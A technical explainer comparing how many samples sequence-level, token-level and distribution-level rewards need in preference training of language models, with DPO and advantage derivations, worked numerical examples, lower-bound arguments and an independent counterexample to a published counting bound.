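# How many samples sequence-level, token-level and distribution-level rewards need when language models are trained on human preferences

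## What is being chosen, rewarded and counted

Preference training is a late stage in training a language model. A developer starts with a model that already writes fluent text, collects human judgements about which of two responses to a prompt is better, and adjusts the model to make the preferred kind of response more likely. The best-known family of methods is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). In its classical form, the developer first fits a reward model, a network that predicts how highly people would rate a response. A reinforcement learning algorithm such as proximal policy optimisation (PPO) then samples responses from the language model and makes those with high predicted reward more probable. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), replaced both steps with one that fits the language model directly to the preference pairs.

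The training signal can score a whole response, each word in it, or even words that the model could have written but did not. *DPO Meets PPO* (Zhong, Shan and colleagues, 2024) and *Advantage-Guided Distillation for Preference Alignment in Small Language Models* (Gao, Wan and colleagues, 2025) argue that finer signals need far fewer samples. By Gao and colleagues' analysis, the number needed is constant for the finest kind of reward and exponential in the remaining length for the coarsest. Whether these figures apply to a real training run depends on what the model chooses, what the reward scores, and what counts as one sample.

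### A response as a series of choices

A language model produces text one token at a time, where a token is a word or a piece of a word. Each token comes from a vocabulary of K tokens, and K is commonly in the tens of thousands or more. The prompt and the tokens written so far form the prefix, s. At each prefix, the model computes a probability π(a|s) for every token a in the vocabulary, and these probabilities are its policy. The sampler draws a token from the policy, appends it to the prefix and repeats until it draws an end-of-sequence token or reaches a length limit. A full response has H tokens, and n is the number still to be chosen at a given prefix, including the next one.

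Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, and Zhong and colleagues independently described this process in reinforcement learning terms, with the prefix as the state s and the next token as the action a. Unlike in most reinforcement learning problems, the transition only appends the token, so s and a fully determine the next state s′. Some of the algebra below relies on this. It would fail in a dialogue where a user replies halfway through, because the next prefix would then contain text that the model did not choose.

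One can also treat the whole response as a single choice, a setting theorists call a contextual bandit. The original derivation of DPO took this view. Ordinary PPO training combines elements of both. As Zhong and colleagues point out, PPO works token by token, but common open-source implementations put the reward model's score on the last token and give every earlier token a learned reward of zero.

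### Three rewards for one short response

Suppose the vocabulary has only two tokens, "hot" and "tea", and every response is two tokens long. The prompt asks for a drink order. People like "hot tea" best (a reward of 2), find "tea tea" acceptable (1), and see no value in "tea hot" or "hot hot" (0 each). The model writes "hot tea".

| Kind of reward | What it attaches to | Values for "hot tea" |
|---|---|---|
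| Sequence-level | the finished response | 2 |
| Token-level | each token that was chosen | "hot" 0.54, then "tea" 0.57 |
| Distribution-level | every token in the vocabulary at each prefix, chosen or not | at the start: "hot" 0.54, "tea" −0.27; after "hot": "tea" 0.57, "hot" −1.43 |

The distribution-level reward covers the two tokens that the model did not choose. The decimals are calculated from the four response rewards, as shown below once the reference policy and the penalty have been introduced. The token values add up to 1.11 rather than 2 because the remaining 0.89 is attributed to the prompt.

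In the experiments of Gao and colleagues, all three rewards come from the same two models, a teacher trained with DPO and the same teacher before that training. The token-level reward is a scaled log ratio of the two models' probabilities for the chosen token. The sequence-level reward is the sum of these log ratios over the response, given at the end, and the distribution-level reward is the same log ratio for every possible next token after a given prefix. The comparison therefore varies how much of one signal reaches the model being trained, rather than the kind of human label used.

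### From human comparisons to a training loss

People compare finished responses; they rarely put numbers on them. The Bradley–Terry model links the two. For a prompt x and responses y₁ and y₂ it assumes

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}},$$

where the left side is the probability that a person prefers y₁, r is the unobserved reward, and σ is the logistic function. In the drinks example "hot tea" beats "tea tea" with probability σ(1), about 0.73. Only the difference matters, so adding the same amount to every response to a prompt changes no prediction. Comparisons can never reveal the absolute level of reward for a prompt.

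Training then looks for a policy with high reward that stays close to the reference policy π_ref, the model before preference training:

$$\max_{\pi}\; \mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big).$$

The first term is the average reward of responses sampled from π. The second is the KL penalty, which is the Kullback–Leibler divergence weighted by β > 0. The divergence is the average, over the same responses, of log[π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)]. It is zero when the two policies agree and positive otherwise. Rafailov and colleagues give the usual reasons for the penalty, which are that a reward model is accurate only on text similar to what it was fitted on, and that without the penalty the policy can collapse onto a few high-scoring answers.

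This problem has an exact solution,

$$\pi^*(y\mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}, \qquad Z(x)=\sum_{y}\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)\,e^{r(x,y)/\beta}.$$

The optimal policy takes the reference probabilities, multiplies each by an exponential of the reward, and rescales by Z(x) so that they sum to one. A short proof appears in *Policy Optimization With Multiple Verifiers via Pareto Rankings* (2026). Solving the formula for r and substituting the result into the objective gives β log Z(x) − β KL(π‖π\*). The first term does not depend on π, and the second has a maximum of zero, reached exactly when π = π\*. The best attainable value for the prompt is therefore β log Z(x).

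Computing Z(x) would take a sum over every possible response. DPO avoids it. Solved for the reward, the formula reads

$$r(x,y) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)} + \beta\log Z(x),$$

and since both responses in a comparison share the prompt, the Z term cancels in the Bradley–Terry difference. What remains contains only policies. Writing y_w for the preferred response, y_l for the other, D for the set of comparisons and π_θ for the model with trainable parameters θ, the DPO loss is

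$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y_w,y_l)\sim D}\left[\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w\mid x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l\mid x)}\right)\right].$$

Minimising this loss raises the probability of the preferred response relative to the other. The updates are largest for pairs that the current model ranks wrongly. Training uses no reward model and samples no new responses.

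### The advantage identity

The same log ratio also has a meaning for each token. Let r(s,a) be the reward for token a at prefix s. When people judge only finished responses, this reward is zero for every token except the last, where it equals the whole score. Let V\*(s) be the largest expected total of rewards minus KL penalties from prefix s onwards. Let Q\*(s,a) be the same total when a is the next token, excluding the KL penalty for a itself. The derivation is slightly shortened from Gao and colleagues.

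Appending a token moves the model to a known prefix, so

$$Q^*(s,a) = r(s,a) + V^*(s'),$$

with V\* = 0 after the response has ended. At prefix s the policy picks its probabilities to maximise the average of Q\* minus the KL charge:

$$V^*(s) = \max_{\pi}\sum_{a}\pi(a\mid s)\left[Q^*(s,a) - \beta\log\frac{\pi(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}\right].$$

The probabilities must sum to one, which brings in a Lagrange multiplier λ. Setting the derivative for each token to zero gives

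$$Q^*(s,a) - \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)} = \beta + \lambda.$$

The right side is the same for every token. At the optimum, then, the square bracket has one constant value across the vocabulary, and V\*(s), being its average, equals that constant. Moving terms across yields the identity:

$$\mathrm{Adv}(s,a) = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s) = \beta\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(a\mid s)}.$$

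A token's advantage is β times the log of the ratio of its probability under the optimal policy to its probability under the reference policy. Because the optimal policy's probabilities must sum to one, V\*(s) = β log Σₐ π_ref(a|s) exp(Q\*(s,a)/β), which is a soft maximum of Q\* that gives more weight to tokens with high probability under the reference policy.

In the drinks example, β = 1, and the reference policy opens with "hot" with probability 0.25 and "tea" with probability 0.75, then chooses between two second tokens with equal probability. V\* is computed from the last token backwards. It is log(½e² + ½e⁰) = 1.43 after "hot", log(½e¹ + ½e⁰) = 0.62 after "tea", and log(0.25·e^1.43 + 0.75·e^0.62) = 0.89 for the prompt. Subtracting gives the advantages in the table, such as 1.43 − 0.89 = 0.54 for opening with "hot". The optimal policy opens with "hot" with probability 0.43, and log(0.43/0.25)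 is also 0.54.

"Hot" has the higher advantage, yet π\* still opens with "tea" more often, 57% of the time, because the reference policy gave "tea" a much higher probability. The token with the highest Q\* can therefore differ from the most probable token under π\*. Papers that seem to share a notation can define Q\* differently. Zhong and colleagues, and Rafailov and colleagues in their 2024 paper, include the term β log π_ref(a|s) in Q\*. Their Q\* − V\* equals β log π\*(a|s), with no reference policy in it, and ranking tokens by their Q\* would pick "tea". Both conventions are valid, but copying an identity from a paper that uses one into a paper that uses the other introduces an error.

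Over a whole response the advantages telescope. Each equals r(s,a) + V\*(s′) − V\*(s), and the V\* of each prefix appears once with a plus and once with a minus, except at the two ends:

$$\sum_{t=1}^{H}\mathrm{Adv}(s_t,a_t) = \sum_{t=1}^{H} r(s_t,a_t) - V^*(x).$$

The sum equals the response's total reward minus V\* of the prompt, and V\* of the prompt is the β log Z(x) from earlier. For "hot tea" this gives 0.54 + 0.57 = 2 − 0.89. The derivation in Zhong and colleagues shows where the append-only transition is needed. If the next state were uncertain, there would be a leftover term for the difference between the expected V\* and the V\* of the state actually reached.

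Because V\*(x) is the same for two responses to one prompt, the advantages predict the same preferences as the original rewards. Comparisons of finished responses depend only on each response's total reward, so a reward of 2 given at the end and the same 2 spread over several tokens produce the same preference probabilities under the Bradley–Terry model, and they lead to the same π\*. The advantage divides credit among the tokens in the particular way that π\* determines.

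### Replacing the optimal policy with a trained one

Researchers don't have π\*, so they use a DPO-trained model, π_dpo, in its place. Gao and colleagues justify this by showing that the two training problems share an optimum. Zhong and colleagues call π_dpo a proxy and write an approximation sign, which is more accurate. Any policy is optimal for some reward, namely its own log ratio to the reference policy, so a trained model's log ratios are always true advantages for some reward, but it is uncertain whether that reward is the one behind the human judgements.

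Some evidence suggests that a model trained on judgments of whole summaries can learn which tokens are wrong. In 2024 Rafailov and colleagues took a correct summary of a post about a job offer, changed the salary from 38k to 250k and the entry-level job to a management one, and computed a DPO-trained model's log ratio for each token. The false tokens stood out, and the values changed little elsewhere, though the training data contained only judgments of whole summaries. This is a hand-picked example from a 2.8-billion-parameter model, and the researchers call for larger studies.

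Gopalan, Chowdhury and Banerjee (2025), in *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, show that DPO can fail as a substitute for the penalised objective even with unlimited clean data. The two are equivalent only if the policy can represent every possible set of probabilities, which a neural network cannot do because it has far fewer parameters than there are responses. DPO then fits the nearest reward that the network can express, and which reward is nearest depends on how often each pair of responses was compared. In their example, three responses A, B and C have rewards 2, 3 and 1, and the policy has one parameter, which can raise A's probability only by lowering B's. If most comparisons are between A and C, training makes A more likely and B, the best response, less likely, and average reward falls below that of the untrained model. The example proves that such reversals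 are possible but gives little indication of their size in a large network.

*KL-Regularized RLHF with Multiple Reference Models* (2025) notes that DPO's guarantees may also fail when the data provide only partial coverage, meaning that the comparisons give too little probability to some of the responses that matter. The per-token values also change during training. In *Se-DPO* (2026), the fifth of tokens with the largest log ratios during training had limited overlap with the top fifth at the final checkpoint. A token-level reward computed from a DPO model therefore depends partly on when training stopped.

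### What counts as a sample, and towards what goal

Sample complexity is the number of samples needed to reach a stated goal. Papers on preference training use "sample" to mean at least five different things.

| One sample | What goes in | What comes out |
|---|---|---|
| Human comparison | two finished responses to a prompt | one preference |
| Scored response | one finished response | one number |
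| Scored token | one prefix and one token | one number |
| Rollout | one prefix | one completion sampled from a policy |
| Forward pass of a teacher | one prefix | probabilities for all K tokens |

These units cannot be converted into one another at a fixed rate. A human comparison takes a person's time and yields at most one bit. A teacher's forward pass takes computation and yields K numbers, but the teacher learned its preferences from comparisons collected earlier. Gao and colleagues find that the distribution-level reward needs no additional sampling, but this does not count the teacher's DPO training or the forward passes. Each prefix needs two passes, one through each teacher model. Gao and colleagues computed these in advance and kept only the 50 most probable tokens at each position.

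Sample counts can also differ by a factor of H because papers define "sample" differently. Zhong and colleagues count a complete response with all H of its token scores as one sample under token-level rewards, while Gao and colleagues count one candidate token at one prefix.

Goals vary as well as units. Gao and colleagues ask how many samples it takes to find the best next token at a single prefix. The counting argument in Zhong and colleagues is about the best complete response to a single prompt. Someone running a training job usually wants instead a policy that does well on average over many prompts, most of them unseen. The usual measure is the average shortfall, V\*(x) minus the value the learned policy achieves, and a small shortfall is good enough.

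The best next token, the one with the highest Q\*, may not begin the response with the highest reward, even when Q\* is known exactly. Suppose β = 1 and there are two possible opening tokens. The first leads to a reward of 3 if followed by a continuation to which the reference policy gives 1% probability, and to 0 otherwise, so its Q\* is log(0.99 + 0.01·e³), about 0.17. The second always leads to a reward of 1, so its Q\* is 1. The second is therefore the best next token, although the best response begins with the first. The two goals coincide only as β shrinks towards zero.

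Results that use different units or goals can both be true even when they seem to conflict. Zhong and colleagues prove that finding the single best response from sequence-level scores takes a number of scored responses exponential in H. They also prove that a near-optimal policy can be learned from preferences between whole responses, with an error that typically falls as one over the square root of the number of comparisons. The first result is about finding the exact best response, with no assumption that would let the score of one response inform a guess about another. The second allows a small error averaged over prompts, and it holds when reward is a linear function of known features and the data cover what the optimal policy would write.

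## Counting evaluations when the rewards are exact

Suppose that every score is exact and that a learner, meaning any procedure that requests scores and then names a token, may request the score of any text. Gao and colleagues give the number of requests needed to find the best next token as O(1) for a distribution-level reward, O(K) for a token-level reward and O(K^(T−t)) for a sequence-level reward, where O(·) describes growth and ignores constant factors. The O(1) and O(K) counts depend heavily on what the scores already contain.

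### Where the three counts come from

With a distribution-level reward, one request returns a value for every next token at prefix s, and the learner picks the token with the largest value. If the values are advantages, this is also the token with the highest Q\*, because V\*(s) is the same for every token at that prefix. One request is enough regardless of the vocabulary size or how much of the response remains.

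With a token-level reward, the learner needs K requests, one for each of the K tokens, because any token it skips might be the best.

With a sequence-level reward, the learner can score only finished responses. To get Q\* for a candidate token a, it must combine the scores of every possible way of finishing the response after a. Working backwards from the last token with the soft maximum from the previous section gives

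$$Q^*(s,a) = \beta \log \sum_{c} \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(c\mid s,a)\, e^{r(s,a,c)/\beta},$$

where c runs over all completions of n − 1 tokens and r(s,a,c) is the score of the finished response. Rohatgi, Shetty and colleagues (2025), in *Taming Imperfect Process Verifiers*, use the same identity. The sum has K^(n−1) terms and there are K candidate tokens, so the learner needs K · K^(n−1) = K^n scores.

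Gao and colleagues write the exponent as T − t and describe it as the length of the sequences to explore. This exponent equals n if T is the full response length and t is the number of tokens already written. If t is instead the position of the next token, then n = T − t + 1, and K^(T−t) is the number of completions for each candidate next token rather than the total.

With K = 3 and n = 3, there are 27 possible responses, nine for each opening token, and one more token would make it 81. If one of the three tokens ends the response early, the number falls from 27 to 15, but it still grows exponentially with length. With a realistic vocabulary of 32,000 tokens and ten tokens remaining, which is shorter than many sentences, there are 32,000^10, or about 1.1 × 10^45, possibilities.

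| Reward | One evaluation returns | Evaluations needed | K = 3, n = 3 | K = 32,000, n = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Distribution-level | values for all K tokens at a prefix | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Token-level | the value of one token at a prefix | K | 3 | 32,000 |
| Sequence-level | the score of one finished response | K^n | 27 | about 10^45 |

At a billion scores a second, the last entry would take more than 10^28 years. Practical methods therefore score only a sample of completions and accept an estimate.

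### One good response among K^n

In the worst case, even a cleverer procedure cannot find the best token from fewer exact scores. Suppose every response scores 0 except one, which scores R > 0, and the learner does not know which one it is. If the reference policy gives every response some probability, then for any β, Q\* is positive for the first token of that response and zero for every other token. Finding the best next token therefore requires finding out how that response begins.

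A score of 0 rules out only the response that was scored. Suppose the learner has scored fewer than (K−1)K^(n−1) responses and seen only zeros. More than K^(n−1) responses then remain unscored. Only K^(n−1) begin with any given token, so the unscored ones begin with at least two different tokens, and any of those tokens could be the best. The learner therefore needs (K−1)K^(n−1) evaluations to be certain in the worst case, which is 18 of the 27 when K and n are both 3. That many is also enough, because a learner that has scored every response beginning with K − 1 of the tokens can infer the answer for the last one.

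Choosing at random does not help much. Place the hidden response uniformly at random and allow q evaluations. They hit it with probability at most q/K^n. If they all miss, the learner has to guess an opening token, and such a guess adds at most 1/K to its chance of success. So

$$P(\text{correct token}) \le \frac{q}{K^n} + \frac{1}{K}.$$

A randomised learner is a mixture of deterministic ones. Each of those is subject to this limit on average over the possible locations, so the mixture is too, and for some location it does no better than the limit. To be right two thirds of the time at every location, it therefore needs at least (2/3 − 1/K)K^n evaluations. For K = 32,000 and n = 10, that is still close to 10^45.

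*On the Query Complexity of Verifier-Assisted Language Generation* (Botta, Li and colleagues, 2025) uses the same style of argument but hides the secret in the language model rather than in the reward. The task is to output a string of D bits that has an even number of ones, which is easy to check, and that the model could have produced. The model picks the first D − 1 bits by fair coin flips. It then picks the last bit to make the number of ones odd, except after one secret prefix, where it makes the number even. The learner must find that prefix among 2^(D−1) possibilities. The paper gives a bound of 2^(D−1) expected queries. Searching in random order without repeats takes about half that on average, so the constant looks slightly too large, but the exponential growth is correct.

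How much a hidden response matters is a separate question from how hard it is to find. Under a uniform reference policy, the value of the best policy in the example is

$$V^*(s) = \beta\log\!\Big(1 + K^{-n}\big(e^{R/\beta}-1\big)\Big).$$

The reference policy has an expected reward of R/K^n, which is practically zero. For K = 32,000, n = 10, R = 1 and β = 0.1, the best policy's expected reward minus its KL penalty is only about 2 × 10^−42, so a learner that never finds the hidden response loses essentially nothing. The KL penalty outweighs the reward from concentrating on a response that the reference policy almost never generates. The response starts to matter only when R/β approaches n log K, which is about 104 here. Identifying the exact best token can therefore be exponentially hard even when failing to identify it makes no practical difference.

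Large rewards remove this escape. Rege (2026), in *The Role of Generator Access in Autoregressive Post-Training*, proves an exponential lower bound for learning a policy that is only close to optimal under the KL-penalised objective. On one hard prompt, a single response earns a reward, and the size of that reward grows linearly with the length of the response, so missing it costs a fixed multiple of β. The reference policy mildly favours each token on the path to the rewarded response. The first D tokens of the path are known, the next L are hidden, and the final token is one of two, which leaves N = 2K^L candidates. The learner can sample complete responses from the reference policy and inspect all the next-token probabilities along them, and it can separately request rewards. After q_g sampled responses and q_r reward requests, there is some instance on which its chance of success is at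 most

$$q_g\,p_+^{D} + \frac{q_r}{N} + \frac{4}{N-q_r},$$

where p₊ < 1 is the reference policy's probability for each correct token. The first term bounds the chance that a sampled response follows the known opening far enough to reveal anything about the hidden part. The remaining terms cover a lucky reward request and a lucky final policy. Reward requests that miss can only rule out candidates one at a time.

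The same problem becomes easy if the learner may return to a prefix it has already built and repeatedly sample the next token there. It can then recover the hidden path one token at a time, using roughly H log H samples, and determine the last token with a single reward request. The reward still scores only finished responses. Information about individual prefixes, which here comes from the reference policy, removes the exponential growth.

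### Ruling out whole branches with token rewards

Token-level rewards can supply that information directly. Zhong and colleagues compare them with sequence-level rewards in Proposition 3.2 by counting the complete responses needed to find the best one. They define both rewards using the probabilities p that a strong language model, acting as judge, assigns to text. The sequence-level reward for a response y to a prompt x is log p(y|x), and the token-level reward is log p of each token given its prefix. The token rewards add up to the sequence reward, and the best response is the one the judge is most likely to write.

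To measure how strongly the judge favours some response, Zhong and colleagues assume that at least one response has probability K^(−ξ) or more. Setting ξ = H always works, because K^H probabilities that sum to one can't all lie below K^(−H). A small ξ means the judge concentrates on a few responses. By the proposition, finding the best response takes K^H samples with sequence-level rewards, while K^min(ξ+1, H) samples are enough with token-level rewards.

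Token-level rewards save evaluations by letting the learner prune. A prefix's probability cannot rise as tokens are added, so once it falls below K^(−ξ), no response that begins with that prefix can be the best. If the learner samples such a response, the token rewards show where the probability crossed the threshold, and the learner can discard every response that shares the prefix up to that point. A sequence-level score gives only the final probability, not where it crossed the threshold, so in general the learner can discard only the response it sampled.

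To count the samples, Zhong and colleagues picture the responses as a tree. They mark each prefix at which the probability first drops below the threshold, and each complete response that stays at or above it. Every path from the root to a complete response passes through exactly one marked node, and each new sample can identify a new one. The number of marked nodes is therefore an upper limit on the number of samples. In the proof, they assert that there are at most K^(ξ+1) marked nodes.

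A small example shows that this assertion is wrong. The example is an independent calculation, not a published correction. It has K = 2, H = 4 and ξ = 1, so the threshold is 1/2 and the claimed maximum is 2² = 4. The prefixes of the best response have probabilities 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.6.

| Tokens written | Probability of the best response's prefix | Probability of the branch that leaves it here |
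|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.1 |
| 2 | 0.8 | 0.1 |
| 3 | 0.7 | 0.1 |
| 4 | 0.6 | 0.1 |

Each of the four branches in the last column is below 1/2 and has a parent above 1/2, so all four are marked nodes. The complete best response, at 0.6, is the fifth. The search has to rule five nodes in or out, one more than the claimed maximum.

The error is in the count across depths. The probabilities of all prefixes of a given length sum to one, so at most K^ξ of them can reach the threshold. Each has K children, which allows up to K^(ξ+1) marked nodes at the next depth. This can happen at every depth, so the total can be as large as H · K^(ξ+1).

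In the four-token example, the learner could still need only four samples, because after rejecting four branches it knows that the remaining response is the best. For longer responses, the claimed total is too low. One counterexample again has K = 2 and ξ = 1. The best response keeps a probability of at least 1/2 to the end, and the judge is indifferent between the two tokens after any wrong token. A sampled response then reveals the right token at the position of its first mistake, but nothing about later positions. In the worst case, each new response makes its first mistake at the first position the learner does not yet know, so the search takes H samples. Proposition 3.2 would give a total of only four for any response length.

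A bound of H · K^(ξ+1) is safe and preserves the main conclusion of Zhong and colleagues. For a fixed ξ, the number of samples grows linearly with the length H, whereas K^H grows exponentially.

Whether ξ stays fixed matters more in practice. Zhong and colleagues are surely right to expect ξ to be much smaller than H, since language models do not guess at random, but K^ξ can still be large. Suppose the judge gives each token of its favourite response a probability of 0.8 on average (a geometric mean). The whole response then has probability 0.8^H, and ξ = H log(1.25)/log K. With K = 32,000, ξ is about 0.2 for a ten-token response and about 10.8 for a 500-token response. Although 10.8 is tiny compared with 500, it makes K^(ξ+1) about 10^53. The bound is again exponential in length, with a base of 1.25 instead of 32,000. Even at ξ = 1, the bound is about a billion samples before multiplying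 by H. Proposition 3.2 is therefore good evidence that the position of a mistake is worth knowing, but much weaker evidence about how many responses a training run needs.

The K^H figure for sequence-level rewards is also a worst case. It applies when the judge gives one response a probability of 1/2 and divides the rest evenly among all the others, because every wrong response then gets the same score. With a different judge, whole-response scores can reveal the answer quickly. Rege considers a model with a single hidden path. Each correct token has a probability above 1/K, each wrong token has a lower one, and after the first wrong token all tokens are equally likely. The learner may request log p of any complete response, which is the sequence-level reward in Zhong and colleagues.

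To find the first token, the learner fixes an arbitrary ending, attaches each of the K possible opening tokens to it and compares the K scores. The correct opening always scores highest. For example, suppose that K = 3, that a correct token has probability 0.5 and each wrong one 0.25, and that after a wrong token every token has probability 1/3. A three-token response that is correct at the first token and wrong at the second has probability 0.5 × 0.25 × 1/3, about 0.042, while one that is wrong at the first token has probability 0.25 × 1/3 × 1/3, about 0.028. The learner keeps the best opening and repeats the comparison at the next position. Finding all H tokens this way takes H · K scores, which is 9 in this example, while scoring every possible response would take 27. For ten tokens from a vocabulary of 32,000, it takes 320,000 scores instead of about 10^45.

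Sequence-level scores require exponentially many evaluations when the score of one response gives no information about the scores of similar responses, but not in general. Human preferences presumably give some but not complete information of this kind, since a response with one poor word usually deserves a better score than nonsense.

### What the small counts assume

The O(K) count for token-level rewards holds only if each token's reward reflects what follows, which an ordinary reward for the current step does not. Suppose token A earns 1 immediately and nothing afterwards, while token B earns 0 immediately and 5 at the next token, whatever that token is. A learner that compares the candidates' immediate rewards picks A and gets 1 instead of 5. Checking more candidates at the same prefix would not reveal the mistake.

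A learner that sees only immediate rewards has to look ahead to choose correctly. In the worst case it needs the reward of every token at every prefix that could follow, which takes K + K² + … + K^n evaluations. For K = 3 and n = 3 that is 39 evaluations, more than the 27 finished responses. Token-level rewards may still permit pruning, but the pruning in Proposition 3.2 relied on the rewards being log-probabilities. Because log-probabilities are never positive, later tokens could not make up for a bad start, as they can when rewards are arbitrary.

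An advantage already includes the lookahead to later rewards. Let β = 1 and let the reference policy give A and B equal probability. The values Q\* are 1 for A and 5 for B, V\* is log(½e¹ + ½e⁵) = 4.33, and the advantages are −3.33 for A and 0.67 for B. Choosing B secures the reward of 5, so the next token, which earns that reward, has an advantage of 0.

In Gao and colleagues' experiments, the token-level reward is the teacher's log ratio, an estimated advantage, so K evaluations would be enough to find the token with the highest reward. In their formal account of the O(K) count, however, they use a reward r(s,a) and a transition to the next prefix, and in their illustration they add that the learner may consider future rewards. The O(K) count does not follow if r(s,a) is an immediate reward.

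Replacing the immediate reward with one that accounts for future outcomes can greatly reduce the number of evaluations. Botta and colleagues give a simple example in which a model writes D bits at random and the only acceptable string is all zeros. With a check that works only on complete strings, the model has to produce 2^D strings on average, which takes D · 2^D token draws. With a perfect check that reports whether a prefix can still lead to an acceptable string, each position takes two draws on average, for 2D in total. At D = 10 the figures are 10,240 and 20. For a vocabulary of K tokens, testing every candidate at each position takes at most K · D checks. However, the perfect check already contains the solution to the search problem, and these counts leave out the work of building it.

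The same applies to the O(1) count. Rohatgi and colleagues note that exact values would make it easy to generate from the optimal policy, but computing them is typically intractable. A teacher trained on preferences supplies approximate values, and developers can spread the work of training it over many prefixes.

A distribution-level reward needs O(1) requests, but the computation still grows with K because the learner has to read K numbers and make K − 1 comparisons to find the largest. One distribution-level request can even require the same computation as K token-level requests. To calculate the probability of a single token, a standard language model computes a score for every token in the vocabulary and normalises them, so the same pair of forward passes yields one log ratio or all K of them. The requests then differ in how many of those numbers the learner receives. If the token-level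 scorer is instead a separate network that takes a prefix and one candidate token as input, K evaluations may require K passes.

Exactness matters as well, because small errors can build up along a response. In an example from Rohatgi and colleagues, a reference policy draws uniformly from the tokens *a*, *b* and *c*, and a response is acceptable if it contains no *c*. A learned value function overrates every prefix ending in *a* by a factor of 1 + ε. With ε = 0.1, a sampler using this value function picks *a* with probability 0.524 instead of 0.5, which hardly matters for one token. Over 1,000 tokens, it produces about 24 extra *a*'s, or one and a half standard deviations. In general, for responses of H tokens, the gap between the sampled responses and the correct distribution grows at least in proportion to ε√H, until it reaches a constant level.

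Rohatgi and colleagues find that this accumulation does not occur if the approximate values are the exact values for some other reward. The full log ratio between two language models meets that condition, as the previous section showed. A teacher's advantages should therefore avoid this failure, though they may still represent the wrong reward.

### Two meanings of "best token"

Even with exact advantages, the count answers a question that someone training a model may not be asking. Suppose there are two tokens, the reference policy gives them probabilities 0.9 and 0.1, their Q\* values are 0 and 0.1, and β = 0.1. Then

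$$V^* = 0.1\,\log(0.9\,e^{0} + 0.1\,e^{1}) \approx 0.016,$$

so the advantages are about −0.016 and 0.084. The second token is the best by Q\* and by advantage. But the optimal policy chooses the first token with probability 0.9/(0.9 + 0.1e), or 77%.

The drinks example had the same feature, and the consequences for training can be serious. The penalised objective gives these values to four possible policies:

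| Policy | Average Q\* | KL charge | Value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always the second token | 0.100 | 0.230 | −0.130 |
| Always the first token | 0.000 | 0.011 | −0.011 |
| Reference policy, unchanged | 0.010 | 0.000 | 0.010 |
| Optimal policy, 77% first and 23% second | 0.023 | 0.007 | 0.016 |

Always choosing the token with the highest advantage is the worst of the four, and does worse than no training at all. A token's advantage shows whether to raise or lower its probability relative to the reference policy, not which token the model should usually write. In this example, the token with the highest advantage is also the one the model should usually write only if β is below about 0.046, when the difference in Q\* outweighs the reference policy's preference for the first token.

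With a large vocabulary, the token with the highest advantage can be one that the trained model would almost never write. If preference training raises one token's probability from 0.3 to 0.6 and another's from one in a billion to one in a million, the log ratios are 0.69 and 6.9. For an exact optimal policy, the second token really would have a higher Q\*. For a trained teacher, the ratio of two such small probabilities could easily be noise. Gao and colleagues consider only the 50 most probable tokens, which keeps most such cases out of the training signal but also means that their method does not search the full vocabulary for the highest advantage.

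A single distribution-level evaluation can serve any of three goals. To find the token with the highest Q\*, the learner compares the log ratios between the preference-trained teacher and the reference model. To find the optimal policy's most likely token, it needs only the teacher's probabilities. To reproduce the optimal policy, it samples from those probabilities. Rohatgi and colleagues adopt the sampling goal, partly because it matches the KL-penalised objective and partly because sampling appears to be more robust when the values are imperfect.

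The goal also determines how much information a token-level signal must carry. Botta and colleagues consider a model that writes random bits and accept any string with at least one 0. A perfect check of whether a prefix can still lead to an acceptable string is enough to produce one every time. For three bits, though, the resulting sampler writes 110 with probability 1/4 and each of the six other acceptable strings with probability 1/8, whereas the correct distribution gives each 1/7. The check passes both an opening 0 and an opening 1, so the sampler picks each half the time. Exact values also measure the share of completions that are acceptable, which is four out of four after an opening 0 and three out of four after an opening 1. A sampler that uses these values opens with 0 with probability 4/7 and produces all seven strings equally often.

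## Estimating the best token from sampled completions

Nobody can score all K^n responses, so in practice a learner samples. For each candidate next token a, it appends a to the prefix, lets the current policy π write the rest of the response m times, scores the m finished responses and averages the scores. The average estimates

$$Q^{\pi}(s,a)=\mathbb{E}_{c\sim\pi(\cdot\mid s,a)}\big[r(s,a,c)\big],$$

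which is the expected reward when a comes next and π writes everything after it. Some process reward models, which score a solution step by step, learn a quantity of this kind. *Process Rewards with Learned Reliability* (2026) defines the quality of a partial solution as the probability that the final answer will be correct given the steps so far, and learns it from a finite number of sampled continuations.

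### Rollouts needed for one token

Suppose rewards lie between 0 and 1. Hoeffding's inequality, a standard limit on how far the average of independent bounded numbers strays from its expected value, gives

$$P\big(|\hat{Q}(s,a)-Q^{\pi}(s,a)|\ge \varepsilon/2\big)\le 2e^{-m\varepsilon^2/2},$$

where Q̂ is the average over m rollouts. With K candidates, the chance that at least one estimate is off by ε/2 or more is at most K times this. Setting that total equal to a tolerated failure probability δ and solving for m gives

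$$m=\frac{2}{\varepsilon^2}\ln\frac{2K}{\delta}.$$

If every token's average is within ε/2 of its true value, the token with the highest average has a true value within ε of the best. At worst, its average is ε/2 too high and the best token's is ε/2 too low.

For ε = 0.1, δ = 0.05 and a vocabulary of 32,000 tokens, the formula gives 2,813 rollouts per token, or about 90 million in all. For a shortlist of 50 tokens, it gives 1,521 per token, or about 76,000 in all. The number of rollouts per token falls by less than half because it grows only with the logarithm of the number of candidates, so nearly all of the saving comes from having fewer candidates to test. The shortlist must contain a good token for this to work.

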